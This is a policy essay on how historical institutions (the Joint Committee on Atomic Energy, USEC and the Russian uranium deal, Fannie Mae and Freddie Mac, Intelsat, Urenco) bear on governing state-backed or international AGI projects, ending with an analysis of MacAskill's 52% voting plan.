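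The members also had local reasons to be enthusiastic. Anderson represented New Mexico, home of Los Alamos, and Senator Henry Jackson represented Washington state, home of the Hanford plutonium works. An enthusiastic committee can still be demanding, and officials may have spoken more freely to people who shared their aims. But members tended to complain that the commission was moving too slowly, so they were not well placed to notice when it was moving too fast.

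Other members of Congress could not easily correct this bias, because the committee had exclusive access to much of the information. Many of them felt inadequately informed about atomic energy, according to a 1974 White House file in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library. In July 1974 the committee voted unanimously for a bill that would require it to report to them every year. The vote came only two and a half years before the House stripped the committee of its power over bills, in January 1977. Congress abolished the committee later that year.

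Congress kept the duty to inform but made the ordinary committees with jurisdiction its recipients. The U.S. Code's *Information and assistance to Congressional committees* still requires the energy secretary to keep them "fully and currently informed". The department had this duty throughout the years of lost documents that Rudman's panel described, so the wording alone evidently gave Congress little control.

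The Joint Committee had greater power, but officials still concealed much of the truth about the radiation experiments while it existed. The most important congressional report on the experiments came in 1986, from an ordinary House subcommittee chaired by Edward Markey. The report attracted little attention until a journalist, Eileen Welsome, identified some of the plutonium patients in 1993, shortly before Clinton ordered his inquiry.

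### What a cleared committee needs

Security clearances let legislators hear secrets but do not necessarily let them act on what they hear. Suppose the managers of a state-backed AI laboratory tell a committee in a closed briefing that they skipped a safety test to meet a deadline. The members cannot tell voters, or colleagues who lack clearance. If another committee controls the laboratory's budget, they can do little more than object. If the managers claim that the test was unnecessary, members without technical staff cannot judge whether that is true. The members might also never have learned about the test if the managers had not mentioned it.

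A duty to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" would help with the last problem, but managers would still decide what is important enough to mention. Congress could also list events that the laboratory must report within a few days, such as a serious accident, a waived safety test or a suspected theft of model weights. The committee's staff would also need the right to visit the laboratory and question its engineers without managers present. At Y-12, a visitor would have learned more from the list of broken cameras than from the ratings.

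Employees need a safe way to reach the committee as well. Ed Whitfield, who chaired the 2005 hearing, said that managers at Los Alamos had retaliated against employees who discovered thefts and major procurement fraud. The Labor Department upheld a complaint from one employee, Joe Gutierrez, who had revealed that the laboratory was breaking the Clean Air Act. Employees of a secret project cannot lawfully take classified evidence to a newspaper, so a committee with clearances may be the only outside body that can hear them.

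The committee would then need a way to act on what it learned. It could hold back part of the laboratory's budget until an outside expert had confirmed a repair. This is easier to use than a threat to close the whole project, which few legislators would carry out. The committee should also be able to publish its findings. The Senate intelligence committee already has a procedure for releasing classified information over the president's objection, but the full Senate has to agree. Because that agreement is hard to get, a committee could more often publish an unclassified summary. Rudman's panel did this in 1999, the first time in more than 35 years that the intelligence board had written a report for the public.

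None of these powers would stop the committee from becoming an advocate, and control of the budget might make that more likely by attracting members whose states benefit from the spending. Congress could limit how long members serve and reserve some seats for members of other committees. It could also give GAO's auditors the same access as the committee, so that the rest of Congress had another source of information. However, more people would then know the secrets, and members who rotated off after a few years would take their expertise with them, whereas the Joint Committee's long-serving members knew the nuclear programme extremely well, partly because many had spent much of their careers promoting it.

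## Privatisation and public guarantees: uranium enrichment and mortgage finance

In the 1990s Congress took uranium enrichment out of the Department of Energy and had the government sell the business to investors. The company, USEC, supplied nearly three-quarters of the enrichment that North American power companies bought. It was also the government's sole agent for buying uranium from dismantled Russian bombs, a job that could cost its shareholders money.

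### A government corporation with a Russian supplier

Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, the form that reactors and bombs need. Enrichment raises that share to 3–5% for most reactors and above 90% for weapons. Companies sell enrichment by the separative work unit, a measure of the effort involved. The business matters because nuclear plants generate roughly a fifth of American electricity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Front End of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2019).

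The Atomic Energy Commission built enrichment plants at Paducah, Kentucky, and Portsmouth, Ohio, in the 1950s to make material for bombs, and switched them to reactor fuel in the 1960s. By 1990 the government was paying the investment bank Smith Barney for advice on selling them. According to Breakthrough Journal's *Don't Leave Uranium Enrichment to the Private Sector (and Russia)*, the bank argued that cost-plus contractors had no incentive to improve the plants. The Energy Policy Act of 1992 then created the United States Enrichment Corporation, a wholly government-owned company that was to lease the plants, make a profit and prepare for a sale.

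In February 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from Russia over 20 years, the equivalent of about 20,000 weapons. Russia would dilute it to reactor grade before shipping it. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2000) explains that Russia expected about $12 billion, $8 billion for enrichment and $4 billion for the natural uranium in the fuel. USEC would recover its costs by reselling the fuel to power companies, so the purchase was supposed to cost taxpayers nothing. Officials also expected that control of the Russian supply would make USEC more competitive and so raise the company's sale price, according to Richard Falkenrath's *The HEU Deal and the U.S. Enrichment Corporation* (1996).

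### The margin on each unit

Falkenrath, then at Harvard, thought USEC was the wrong agent. It could make a unit of enrichment for $60 but had to pay Russia $82. Demand was flat, so each Russian unit replaced one of USEC's own and reduced its profit by $22. The Russian ministry that received the payments also competed with USEC by selling enrichment abroad. And USEC already had more capacity than it could use. Falkenrath did not blame USEC's managers, who he thought were acting as any company's managers would.

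The size of the conflict depends on how one measures USEC's costs. Richard Miller, an analyst for the plants' union, gave later figures at an April 2000 hearing of the House Committee on Commerce, *Privatization of the U.S. Enrichment Corporation* (2000). He put the marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit) at about $60, except in summer, when electricity was more expensive, and the average cost, which includes wages and upkeep, at $95 or more. USEC was paying Russia about $88 per unit. Miller was a critic of the company and used estimates, so the margins below are illustrative.

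| Price to the customer | Own output, at marginal cost | Own output, at average cost | Russian uranium |
|---|---|---|---|
| $110 (average under existing contracts) | $50 | $15 | $22 |
| $80 (a new contract) | $20 | –$15 | –$8 |

While USEC had to keep both plants open, it paid for most of their staff and upkeep however much they produced. The price of Russian uranium was then best compared with the marginal cost of USEC's own production, and by that measure each Russian unit cost the company $28 in lost profit. That is $154 million a year on 5.5 million units, or about $103 million counting only the eight months outside summer. The lower figure is close to the $100 million a year that Miller said USEC had estimated. But if USEC could close a plant and stop paying for it, Russian uranium became the cheaper source by about $7 a unit. The promise to keep both plants open, which seems to protect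 the public, therefore gave USEC a stronger reason to resist the Russian purchase.

### The objection to the sale

GAO doubted that the sale would pay. *Uranium Enrichment* (1995) estimated that it would return between $1.7 billion and $2.2 billion to the Treasury, while Falkenrath reports that GAO valued the corporation at $2.8 billion to $3.5 billion if the government kept it. Most of the gap came from the government's lower borrowing costs, which raise the present value of future profits. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of public ownership, since taxpayers would also have borne the risk that the profits never came.

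Joseph Stiglitz, who chaired President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers until 1997, raised a more basic objection, telling the House Committee on Commerce that the sale had "serious large down-side risks and virtually no upside gains". He argued that a private USEC would try to slow the Russian deliveries, and he doubted that officials could write rules to stop it. He said that USEC had already turned down a Russian offer to sell much more, and had made what he could only interpret as a "hush money" payment to keep this secret. USEC's representatives then assured officials at a White House meeting that they would never slow the deliveries.

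Stiglitz saw few benefits to offset this risk. USEC had already become more efficient as a government corporation. Its few competitors were largely state-owned, so a sale would not expose it to the competition that usually makes privatisation worthwhile. The government wanted the proceeds to help balance the budget, but selling USEC would also mean giving up its future income.

Falkenrath's example of the secret agreement is awkward for his argument, because the government still owned USEC at the time. Public ownership had not made the managers put national security first, perhaps because they were already preparing the company for investors. He answered that a public owner could at least order USEC to accept a lower profit, if senior officials paid attention.

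The defenders replied that the government had other ways to protect the public. Gary Gensler of the Treasury said that about a dozen agencies had reviewed the sale and that the National Security Council had found it consistent with national security. USEC had promised the Treasury to limit layoffs and keep both plants running until 2005. A new committee of officials would supervise the Russian purchase. Ernest Moniz, the under secretary of energy, said USEC had performed satisfactorily as agent and that the government had looked for possible replacements. He also considered the Russian contract an asset to the company, since USEC had negotiated the price itself and chosen to remain the agent.

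The sale went ahead on 28 July 1998. USEC's board had preferred a public share offering to a $1.9 billion buy-out led by the investment firm Carlyle, which would have left the company with more debt and cut about 1,400 jobs within two years. The government received nearly $1.9 billion, including $500 million that USEC borrowed to pay it, and kept another $1.2 billion in cash from the corporation's accounts. USEC's managers also had a personal interest in the outcome. Its chief executive, William Timbers, kept his post, and a congressman citing press reports put his pay package at $2.48 million.

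### Late deliveries and two requests for money

GAO compared the deliveries with the contract as USEC and Russia had amended it:

| Year | Bomb uranium due for dilution (tonnes) | Diluted and delivered (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 10 | 6.1 |
| 1996 | 12 | 12.0 |
| 1997 | 18 | 13.4 |
| 1998 | 24 | 19.1 |
| 1999 | 30 | 24.3 |

Deliveries fell short by 26% in 1997, when the government still owned USEC, and by 19% in 1999, the first full year after the sale. Privatisation therefore cannot explain the whole problem. Timbers could also truthfully say that USEC was ahead of the original schedule, which had called for only 10 tonnes a year until 1999.

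The main cause of the delays was the natural uranium. The 1996 law that prepared USEC for sale replaced its cash payments for this part of the fuel with an equal amount of natural uranium, which Russia had to sell itself. American and European trade limits restricted those sales, and the market price fell below the minimum that Russia would accept. Russia stopped shipments for much of 1997 and again from late 1998. Within months of the share sale, Congress provided $325 million to restart them, although the purchase of Russian fuel was supposed to cost taxpayers nothing. The Department of Energy used the money to buy the unsold uranium from two years of deliveries.

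USEC may have made this worse. Before privatisation, the department had given it about 73 million pounds of natural uranium, which it began selling. Its yearly revenue from these sales rose from $25.9 million in 1997 to $101.6 million in 2000, while prices were falling. The company said it sold prudently, and low-cost foreign mines were also pushing prices down. But USEC's sales reduced what Russia could earn from its own share.

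In autumn 1999 USEC asked for $200 million over two years and considered resigning as agent if it did not get the money. Market prices had fallen below what it was paying Russia. According to GAO, USEC was still making a profit on the Russian fuel because most of its customers had signed older contracts at higher prices. It wanted compensation because its profits were lower than it had expected. The energy secretary replied that its true need might be "much lower, or zero". In December USEC decided to stay on as agent, saying that resigning would cost it more in the long run.

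The government had won, but it had been poorly prepared. The supervisory committee was supposed to have procedures for replacing USEC but had none when the company considered leaving. It kept no records of its meetings. Its members had interviewed other companies but gave GAO no analysis of them, and the Department of Energy depended on USEC for the cost figures it needed to judge the request. GAO recommended a written plan for replacing the agent, but a National Security Council official thought one unnecessary because USEC was unlikely to resign.

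### The promise to keep both plants open

USEC's promise to the Treasury allowed it to close a plant early in certain cases, such as if its credit rating fell below investment grade. On 3 February 2000 the company said it would buy back 20 million of its shares despite poor earnings prospects. Standard & Poor's downgraded it the next day. Miller accused USEC of engineering the downgrade to escape the agreement. His evidence is suggestive, though the weak earnings might have led to a downgrade anyway. That June USEC said it would stop enrichment at Portsmouth in 2001. The Department of Energy later planned to spend $630 million, partly to keep the plant available for a restart.

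The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a much stronger power on paper. The law barred it from certifying USEC's plants if certification would harm the reliable domestic supply of enrichment. The commission reviewed the company's finances after the downgrade, but its chairman concluded that withdrawing the certificate would itself harm the supply. A regulator would have the same difficulty with an AI company if the government had no other source for the models it relied on.

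At the hearing, Representative Bart Stupak described a report that recommended USEC's junk bonds on the grounds that the government would not let the company fail. This is an implicit guarantee, a rescue that lenders expect but the law does not promise. It lets a company borrow more cheaply than its financial condition justifies.

### How the Russian purchase survived

Russia and the United States nevertheless finished the purchase in 2013. It removed all 500 tonnes from Russian weapons, according to the Columbia Climate School (2026). Stiglitz had correctly identified USEC's incentives, but they did not stop the deliveries.

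Russia stayed interested because of the money. *Privatizing U.S. National Security*, an Arms Control Association article highly critical of the American side, put Russia's revenue from the sales at more than half a billion dollars a year. The US government also intervened when the contract alone was not enough. Besides the $325 million, President Clinton issued an order in June 2000 to protect the payments and uranium from a Swiss company's legal claim against Russia that had halted shipments the month before.

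USEC's own interests probably changed too. By 2000 Russian uranium made up more than half of its sales, and with Portsmouth closing, USEC would have struggled to fill its orders without the Russian supply. It was also negotiating to replace the fixed Russian price from 2002 with one slightly below the market price, so that it would no longer risk paying more than its customers would. The Department of Energy's report to Congress (2008) credited the two countries' agents and the government's efforts to protect the uranium market.

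USEC's commercial interest moved closer to the government's as the company gave up its own production. That helped remove the bomb material, but Congress had also wanted a lasting American enrichment industry.

### Bankruptcy and Centrus

USEC's plants used a process that was nearly 50 years old and needed a lot of electricity. Before the sale, the company had planned to replace it with a laser method on which the Department of Energy had spent more than $1.7 billion. USEC suspended the laser project in June 1999, less than a year after the share offering. It later turned to large centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to separate the lighter atoms, and asked the government to guarantee a $2 billion loan for a plant in Ohio.

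The department did not grant the guarantee but kept supporting the project. In 2012 it agreed to pay $280 million of a $350 million test programme (*DOE to finance more research on USEC gas centrifuge technology*, Physics Today, 2012). By September 2015 it had spent about $397 million. GAO had found in 2011 that some of the department's uranium deals with USEC broke federal law because the department had not deposited the value of the net proceeds in the Treasury.

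USEC stopped enrichment at Paducah in 2013 and filed for bankruptcy in March 2014, reporting $70 million in assets and $1.07 billion in liabilities, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *USEC Timeline*. It emerged that September as Centrus Energy, having shed about $530 million of debt and taken on $240 million of new debt (Power Magazine, 2015). Shareholders and lenders bore losses, so the implicit guarantee protected the country's enrichment technology more than it protected investors.

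The department ended its support for the test plant a year later, and Centrus prepared to dismantle it. But in May 2019 the department hired a Centrus subsidiary, without competition, to make fuel for a new generation of reactors. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Office of Nuclear Energy's Contract Award to American Centrifuge Operating, LLC* (2025) found that officials had specified Centrus's centrifuge, which no other company could supply. Centrus's liabilities exceeded its assets, and the department had reduced the company's share of the costs from 50% to 20%. The company proposed to cover part of that share by giving up $7.9 million in fees. Officials answered that only Centrus had the licence and the American technology. This was largely true because the government had paid for much of the technology's development.

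In January 2026 the Centrus subsidiary won $900 million of a new $2.7 billion federal programme, as Powering It All's *Centrus Awarded $900M for Uranium Enrichment* (2026) reported. GAO's *Nuclear Fuel* (2026) found that the Department of Energy had not documented any analysis of whether the programme was large enough to produce the expansion the department wanted. The United States has been unable to enrich uranium for military use since 2013, because its agreements with foreign suppliers restrict their technology to peaceful purposes. Existing stocks should last until the 2040s. NNSA estimates that its plans for a new supply will cost about $140 billion through 2105.

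Privatisation only partly explains this decline. A public corporation would have inherited the same old plants and might also have chosen the laser method. But a public owner could have ordered USEC to spend the money on a replacement instead of on dividends and share buybacks. After the sale, the government had little say over that choice but bore much of the cost when the replacement failed.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

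An implicit guarantee had far larger consequences in American housing. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are companies that Congress chartered to keep money flowing into mortgages. They buy home loans from banks, then either keep them or bundle them into securities and guarantee the payments. Both had private shareholders before 2008. Their securities carried a notice that the government did not guarantee them, but each company had a federal charter, tax privileges, a $2.25 billion credit line at the Treasury and five directors appointed by the president. Investors assumed the government would rescue the companies, so they charged them interest rates only slightly above the government's own.

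The expectation of a government rescue removed a normal check on risk. Suppose a company buys $100 of mortgages with $2.50 of its shareholders' money and $97.50 of borrowed money. If it earns $1 after costs, the shareholders make a 40% return. If the mortgages lose $5, the shareholders lose their $2.50 and the lenders should lose the other $2.50. Lenders who feared that loss would charge more interest or require shareholders to put in more money. Lenders who expect a rescue have little reason to do either, so shareholders can keep the high returns in good years and leave taxpayers with much of the loss in bad ones.

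The $2.50 in this example was the legal minimum capital for every $100 of mortgages that the companies kept. For mortgages they only guaranteed, the minimum was 45 cents per $100. By the end of 2007 the two companies together had about $1 of capital for every $75 of mortgages they owned or guaranteed.

The Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, which regulated Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, was much weaker than the bank regulators. Congress had written the minimum capital levels into law, and the office could not put a failed company into receivership. The companies paid for its work, but Congress had to approve its budget every year, so the companies could influence the office by lobbying Congress. After accounting scandals in 2003 and 2004, the office got both companies to hold 30% more capital than the minimum and limited the growth of their mortgage holdings. In March 2008, with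 house prices falling, it loosened these restrictions so that the companies could buy more mortgages.

Congress replaced the office with a stronger regulator in July 2008. That September the new agency took control of both companies, and the Treasury eventually put about $190 billion into them, though it later received more than that in dividends. The expected rescue was only one reason for their losses. Investment banks such as Lehman Brothers also took enormous risks on mortgages, without a federal charter, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were trying to win back business from them. But as the investment banks' condition worsened, their lenders charged them more, while Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could keep borrowing cheaply until shortly before the government took them over.

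## Sharing control with international partners

USEC bought Russian uranium under a contract, and neither the United States nor Russia had a vote in the other's enrichment business. Intelsat and Urenco shared control among their member countries. Intelsat, the consortium that owned the first global network of communications satellites, gave its members votes in proportion to their expected use of the network. The British, Dutch and German governments have jointly overseen Urenco, a European enrichment company that competed with USEC, since the early 1970s. Proposals for an international AGI project have drawn mainly on Intelsat, though Urenco's technology is more dangerous.

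### The bargain of 1964

The United States could have built the satellites alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, notes that Comsat had ordered the first satellite before any partner signed. But the government wanted the prestige of a network that served poor countries as well as rich ones. It also needed other countries to reserve radio frequencies and allow ground stations on their territory.

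European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, concluded that they lacked the technology, and negotiated as a group. The United States insisted on bringing in Canada, Australia and Japan as a counterweight. The Americans also kept the talks out of the United Nations, where they expected Soviet delays and pressure for one vote per country.

The interim agreements opened for signature on 20 August 1964, two years after Congress passed Comsat's charter. The Americans got good terms quickly by promising to negotiate permanent ones later, when everyone expected the American technical lead to be smaller. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966) gave each member a quota, a percentage that set its votes and its share of the costs and the satellites. The estimated cost was $200 million,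 so the American quota of 61% came to $122 million and the Vatican's 0.05% to $100,000.

Negotiators based the quotas on forecasts of international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. Countries that joined later could together take up to 17% of the total, with every founder's quota shrinking in proportion.

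| Member | Opening quota | Quota if newcomers took the full 17% |
|---|---|---|
| United States (Comsat) | 61.0% | 50.6% |
| Britain | 8.4% | 7.0% |
| France | 6.1% | 5.1% |
| West Germany | 6.1% | 5.1% |
| Canada, Australia and Japan together | 8.5% | 7.1% |
| Other European founders together | 9.9% | 8.2% |
| Newcomers | None | 17.0% |

The annex to the agreement lists the opening American share as 61.0%, which multiplied by 0.83 gives a floor of 50.6%. All 19 quotas in the annex add up to exactly 100%. Hadshar and MacAskill give the opening share as 60.1%, probably because they swapped two digits, and the floor as 50.5%, but 60.1% times 0.83 is 49.9%. The difference matters because members took ordinary decisions by a simple majority, and with 49.9% of the votes Comsat could have lost one if every other member had opposed it.

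### How one vote would have gone

The committee that governed Intelsat had to seek unanimity, and it made most of its decisions unanimously. When it could not reach unanimity, 14 kinds of important decision needed more than a majority. They included the type of satellite, the budget, the rates, large contracts and Comsat's pay as manager. For these decisions, the supporters' combined votes had to exceed the largest member's votes by at least 12.5 points.

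If Comsat had proposed a $30 million contract for the satellites of the first global system, and Canada, Australia and Japan had supported it while all the European members opposed it, the proposal would have failed. It would have had 69.5% of the votes (Comsat's 61 plus the three countries' 8.5) but needed 73.5% (61 plus 12.5). Britain, France or West Germany alone could have changed the result by switching sides.

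After 60 days the required margin fell to 8.5 points, and the same four countries had exactly enough votes to approve the contract. A united Europe could therefore only delay it. The lower margin applied only to choices needed to get the first satellites working, namely the type of satellite, budget items, contracts and launches. The Europeans could still block decisions on rates or Comsat's pay indefinitely.

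The rule gave the United States a veto without naming the country. The other members together had 39% of the votes and needed 73.5%. Even after the maximum dilution, they would have had 49.4% and needed 63.1%.

Dilution made it harder for the Americans to overcome European opposition. If newcomers had taken the full 17%, Canada, Australia and Japan would have been left with a combined 7.1% or so of the votes, and Comsat would have needed another 1.4 points from a newcomer or a European member to get past a blockade. Newcomers might well have supplied those votes.

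### Comsat's conflicting jobs

Comsat cast the American votes, managed the system for all the members, and had its own shareholders to satisfy. As manager, it drew up the budgets, recommended which satellites to build, chose most of the contractors, and signed the contracts in its own name. It could then cast 61% of the votes for its own recommendations.

Comsat's pay as manager illustrates the conflict. The members shared that cost according to their quotas. If Comsat had charged an extra $1 million when its quota was 61%, it would have paid $610,000 of the charge as a member and gained $390,000 at its partners' expense. At a quota of 50.6%, the gain would have been $494,000. It therefore mattered that Comsat's pay was among the decisions that needed the extra 12.5 points.

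The partners had some other protections. The committee had to approve any contract over $500,000, and Comsat had to give representatives the information they needed to do their jobs. Members could nominate technicians to help assess designs, although the committee's choices needed Comsat's approval. When bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery, Comsat was supposed to spread the work among the members' countries in rough proportion to their quotas. This rule had little effect at first because few foreign companies could match the American ones.

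None of this settled what Comsat should do when American foreign policy and its shareholders' interests diverged. The FCC and the State Department argued for years over who could instruct it, and the problem returned when Washington wanted to privatise Intelsat. By then Comsat was the only American investor in Intelsat and had the exclusive right to sell Intelsat's capacity in the United States. The Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Open-Market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act* (1999) describes a bill that would require Comsat to argue aggressively for the privatisation, consult the government before voting on it and follow the government's instructions. Because Lockheed Martin was buying Comsat at the time, the bill would also require the President and the FCC to guard against conflicts of interest if the company was sold.

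Comsat also stood to lose money if the privatisation fell short of the bill's standards. The United States would then have to leave Intelsat, and Comsat would get its investment back at book value instead of the higher market value. A company that represents a country abroad will probably follow instructions more readily if it loses money by ignoring them.

### The permanent agreement of 1973

Talks on the permanent terms began in February 1969 and took more than two years. Japan and Australia offered a compromise that became the basis for the final text. The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) records that the agreement came into force on 12 February 1973.

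Members' shares now followed their actual use of the satellites. On the board, which ran the business, no member could cast more than 40% of the votes however much it used the system, and the other board members divided the excess equally. A substantive decision could pass in either of two ways:

- at least four board members with two-thirds of the votes supported it, or
- all but three of the board members supported it, whatever their share of the votes.

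With 40% of the votes, the United States could still prevent the others from reaching two-thirds. But on a board of 20, any 17 members could pass a proposal regardless of their share of the votes. The United States therefore needed three allies to block a proposal, and at least three other members with 26.7% of the votes between them to pass one. Above the board, an assembly of all the member governments, with one vote each, considered general policy.

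Comsat also lost its place as manager. It kept the technical and operational work under a contract that ended after six years, while an international staff gradually took over. At first, the head of that staff, the secretary general, could observe Comsat's major contract negotiations but not take part in them, and the agreement forbade him to supervise the company. A director general with authority over Comsat was due by the end of 1976.

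The agreement also made it easier for members to launch separate satellites. They had to consult Intelsat first, and if the planned system was international, the assembly would judge whether it would do Intelsat "significant economic harm". But the assembly could only make recommendations.

### What Intelsat achieved and why it ended

Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by July 1969. Hadshar and MacAskill call this proof that a multilateral project can build a commercially and strategically important technology. Intelsat grew from 19 founding members to 143 by 1999. For more than a decade it had almost no competition in international satellite service; its Soviet rival, Intersputnik, stayed small.

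The project was late by its own standard, since the interim agreement had aimed for basic global coverage in the second half of 1967. American control of launchers protected Intelsat's monopoly for a while, an advantage that an AI project might lack, but it also gave Intelsat's partners a motive to break the monopoly. In 1965 the American government banned the launch of rival communications satellites from the United States, and for years no other Western country could put a large satellite into orbit. When France and West Germany wanted to launch their Symphonie satellite, the Americans agreed only if the Europeans did not use it commercially. Symphonie went up on an American rocket in 1974. European officials later gave that condition as a reason for building their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979.

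In the 1980s private companies became able to run international satellites, and in 1984 President Reagan decided to allow competition with Intelsat. GAO told Congress that the new companies found it hard to compete because Intelsat had legal advantages as an intergovernmental body and foreign telephone companies owned much of it. Intelsat's managers also wanted to privatise it, so that they could make decisions faster.

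Intelsat also lost support because of its pricing rules, which required it to charge every customer the same rate for the same type of service. When competition and undersea fibre-optic cables forced it to cut prices on busy routes, it had to cut them for poor countries as well, where it had few competitors. Rich countries saw less and less reason to pay for this, and after the Cold War ended, the United States no longer needed satellites to win over other countries.

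The Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation acknowledged that the United States could by then "influence, but not control" Intelsat. Its bill used access to the American market as leverage, barring Intelsat from selling directly to American customers until it privatised. Congress passed a version of the law in 2000, and Intelsat became a private company in July 2001. Its later owners agreed to sell it to the Luxembourg company SES for $3.1 billion (Communications Daily, *SES/Intelsat Deal Sees Suggestions of C-Band Conditions*, 2024), and SES completed the purchase in July 2025.

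The public mission survived in part. *Communication Breakdown*, a law review article, describes that mission as making international telecommunications available to every country. Some feared that a private owner would abandon unprofitable routes. The members kept a small intergovernmental body, ITSO, to monitor the company's public obligations. According to ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XII(c)(ii)* (2026), members were still discussing how to implement an amendment they had approved in 2007 to protect their shared orbital positions and radio frequencies.

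### Urenco and the theft of its designs

Unlike communications satellites, uranium enrichment technology can help a country build a nuclear bomb. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had each been developing enrichment centrifuges when they signed the Treaty of Almelo in March 1970 and agreed to combine their work. They set up Urenco as a commercial company that sells enrichment services to power companies. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of it, and two German energy companies own the rest.

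The company runs the business, but a Joint Committee of officials from the three governments supervises everything related to the spread of nuclear weapons. The committee decides on exports, security rules, international inspections and changes of ownership. Each government has one vote and decisions must be unanimous, so even the smallest partner can veto a decision.

The Netherlands showed in the late 1970s how such a veto can work. West Germany had agreed to sell reactors to Brazil, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Urenco had a contract to supply the fuel. The Dutch parliament wanted stronger controls on the plutonium that the reactors would produce. The other two partner governments wanted to go ahead, and West Germany could threaten to build its own plant. The contract survived, but the dispute forced the partners to negotiate over the controls, whereas Intelsat's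 1964 rules would have let a dominant member wait 60 days instead.

Urenco did far better commercially than USEC. Its centrifuges used about one-fiftieth as much electricity as USEC's old plants, and it opened a plant in New Mexico in 2010. When the French company Areva bought half of Urenco's centrifuge-making business in 2006, the partner governments kept the design secret by allowing Areva to run the machines in its own enrichment plant only as sealed "black boxes".

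Those precautions came after a disastrous leak. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined an Amsterdam engineering firm that was a subcontractor to Urenco's Dutch partner. His security clearance was limited, but in 1974 the firm sent him to the enrichment plant at Almelo for about two weeks to help translate secret German centrifuge designs into Dutch. He copied designs and learned which companies supplied the parts. Dutch officials became suspicious and had him moved to less sensitive work in October 1975, but they did not arrest him, and he left for Pakistan that December. Ruud Lubbers, then the Dutch economics minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch to leave Khan alone so that it could watch him.

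Pakistan built enrichment plants based on the stolen designs and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan's network also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In 1983, a Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence of trying to obtain secret information, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because he had not received a proper summons.

The partnership contributed to the theft by bringing German designs to a Dutch plant, where Khan, an employee of a subcontractor, could read them. But a purely Dutch programme would have used subcontractors too, and Khan could have stolen its designs instead. The three governments had agreed on who could receive the technology, and the treaty failed because a firm several steps below them let Khan see it, not because a partner government broke its promises.

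### Intelsat as a model for AGI

Hadshar and MacAskill argue that governments that want an international AGI project should consider early Intelsat as a model, alongside the usual examples of the Manhattan Project and CERN (the European physics laboratory). Their reason is that AGI will probably have mainly commercial uses. They would copy three features of Intelsat in particular: weighted votes that leave the United States in charge but give allies a say, a small founding group, and interim terms that the members renegotiate later. They do not claim that Intelsat is clearly the better model, or that an international project would necessarily be a good idea.

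The satellite and AI cases differ in two ways. The American government paid for much early satellite research and owned the rockets, whereas private companies lead in AI and own most of the chips. The United States also depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites. A Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced chip-making machines, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the best chips. That gives allies more bargaining power, which could make a deal fairer but slower.

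The plan to renegotiate may be the hardest feature to transfer to an AGI project. Europeans accepted American control in 1964 partly because they expected to catch up, and to some extent they did. If AGI speeds up AI research itself, the leading country could be much further ahead when the talks begin, and its partners would have little to bargain with. From the American side, Hadshar and MacAskill note that a country whose lead is growing has less reason to give up influence later. Partners would do better to write the later terms into the first agreement, even if that makes it slower to negotiate.

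Intelsat's partners also had a physical check on the United States that they did not need to negotiate. An international call needs a ground station at each end, so the United States could not have used the satellites to reach France without French cooperation. Partners in an AGI project would have no such check unless somebody built one.

### MacAskill's 52% plan

MacAskill outlines an international AGI project in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note whose details he expects to be wrong. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more AI companies to develop AGI and agree to ban frontier training outside the project unless the project permits it. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, despite its chip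 industry, to make it easier for China to join later.

| Holder | Share of equity | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| Eight other founders | 15% together | Yes |
| Countries that follow the project's rules | 10% together | Unclear for those that are not members |
| Later buyers | Up to 23% | Countries only |

Companies and individuals could buy only non-voting shares. In that respect, the plan is more restrictive than philosopher Nick Bostrom's open investment model, which relies on widely available shares in AI companies.

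The United States could make most decisions alone, but major ones, such as choosing the developer, deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. MacAskill's draft treaty leaves out the requirement for the founders' agreement, which is essential. Without it, the allies' influence would depend on a detail of how the project counts votes.

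If the two-thirds threshold applies to all equity, the United States would need another 14.7 points. The other founders would have 15 between them, so it would need the support of nearly all of them or some later members. If only voting shares count, the United States would have 52 of 77 points, or 67.5%, and could take every major decision alone, both before the project sold any of the last 23% and if companies bought all of it. If the 10% for countries that follow the rules also carried no votes, the American share would be 77.6%.

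Requiring six of the nine founders to agree would solve this. So would the 1964 rule, which required 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's share of the votes, whatever that share was. If the United States had 67.5% of the votes, it would need the support of other members with 12.5%, for a total of 80%.

Voting rules would not stop a country from seizing the computers, so MacAskill adds physical safeguards. Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founding countries, so that two-thirds of them would have to agree to unlock the weights.

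The switches would give a small partner real power, but they would also let a single government stop the project, either by mistake or to extract a concession. Dividing the weights protects them best while they are in storage. To run a model, a data centre needs the weights in a form its chips can use, so the country hosting the data centre might be able to copy them at that point. Special hardware could make copying much harder, and the plan probably depends on that hardware.

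### Belfield's allied partnership

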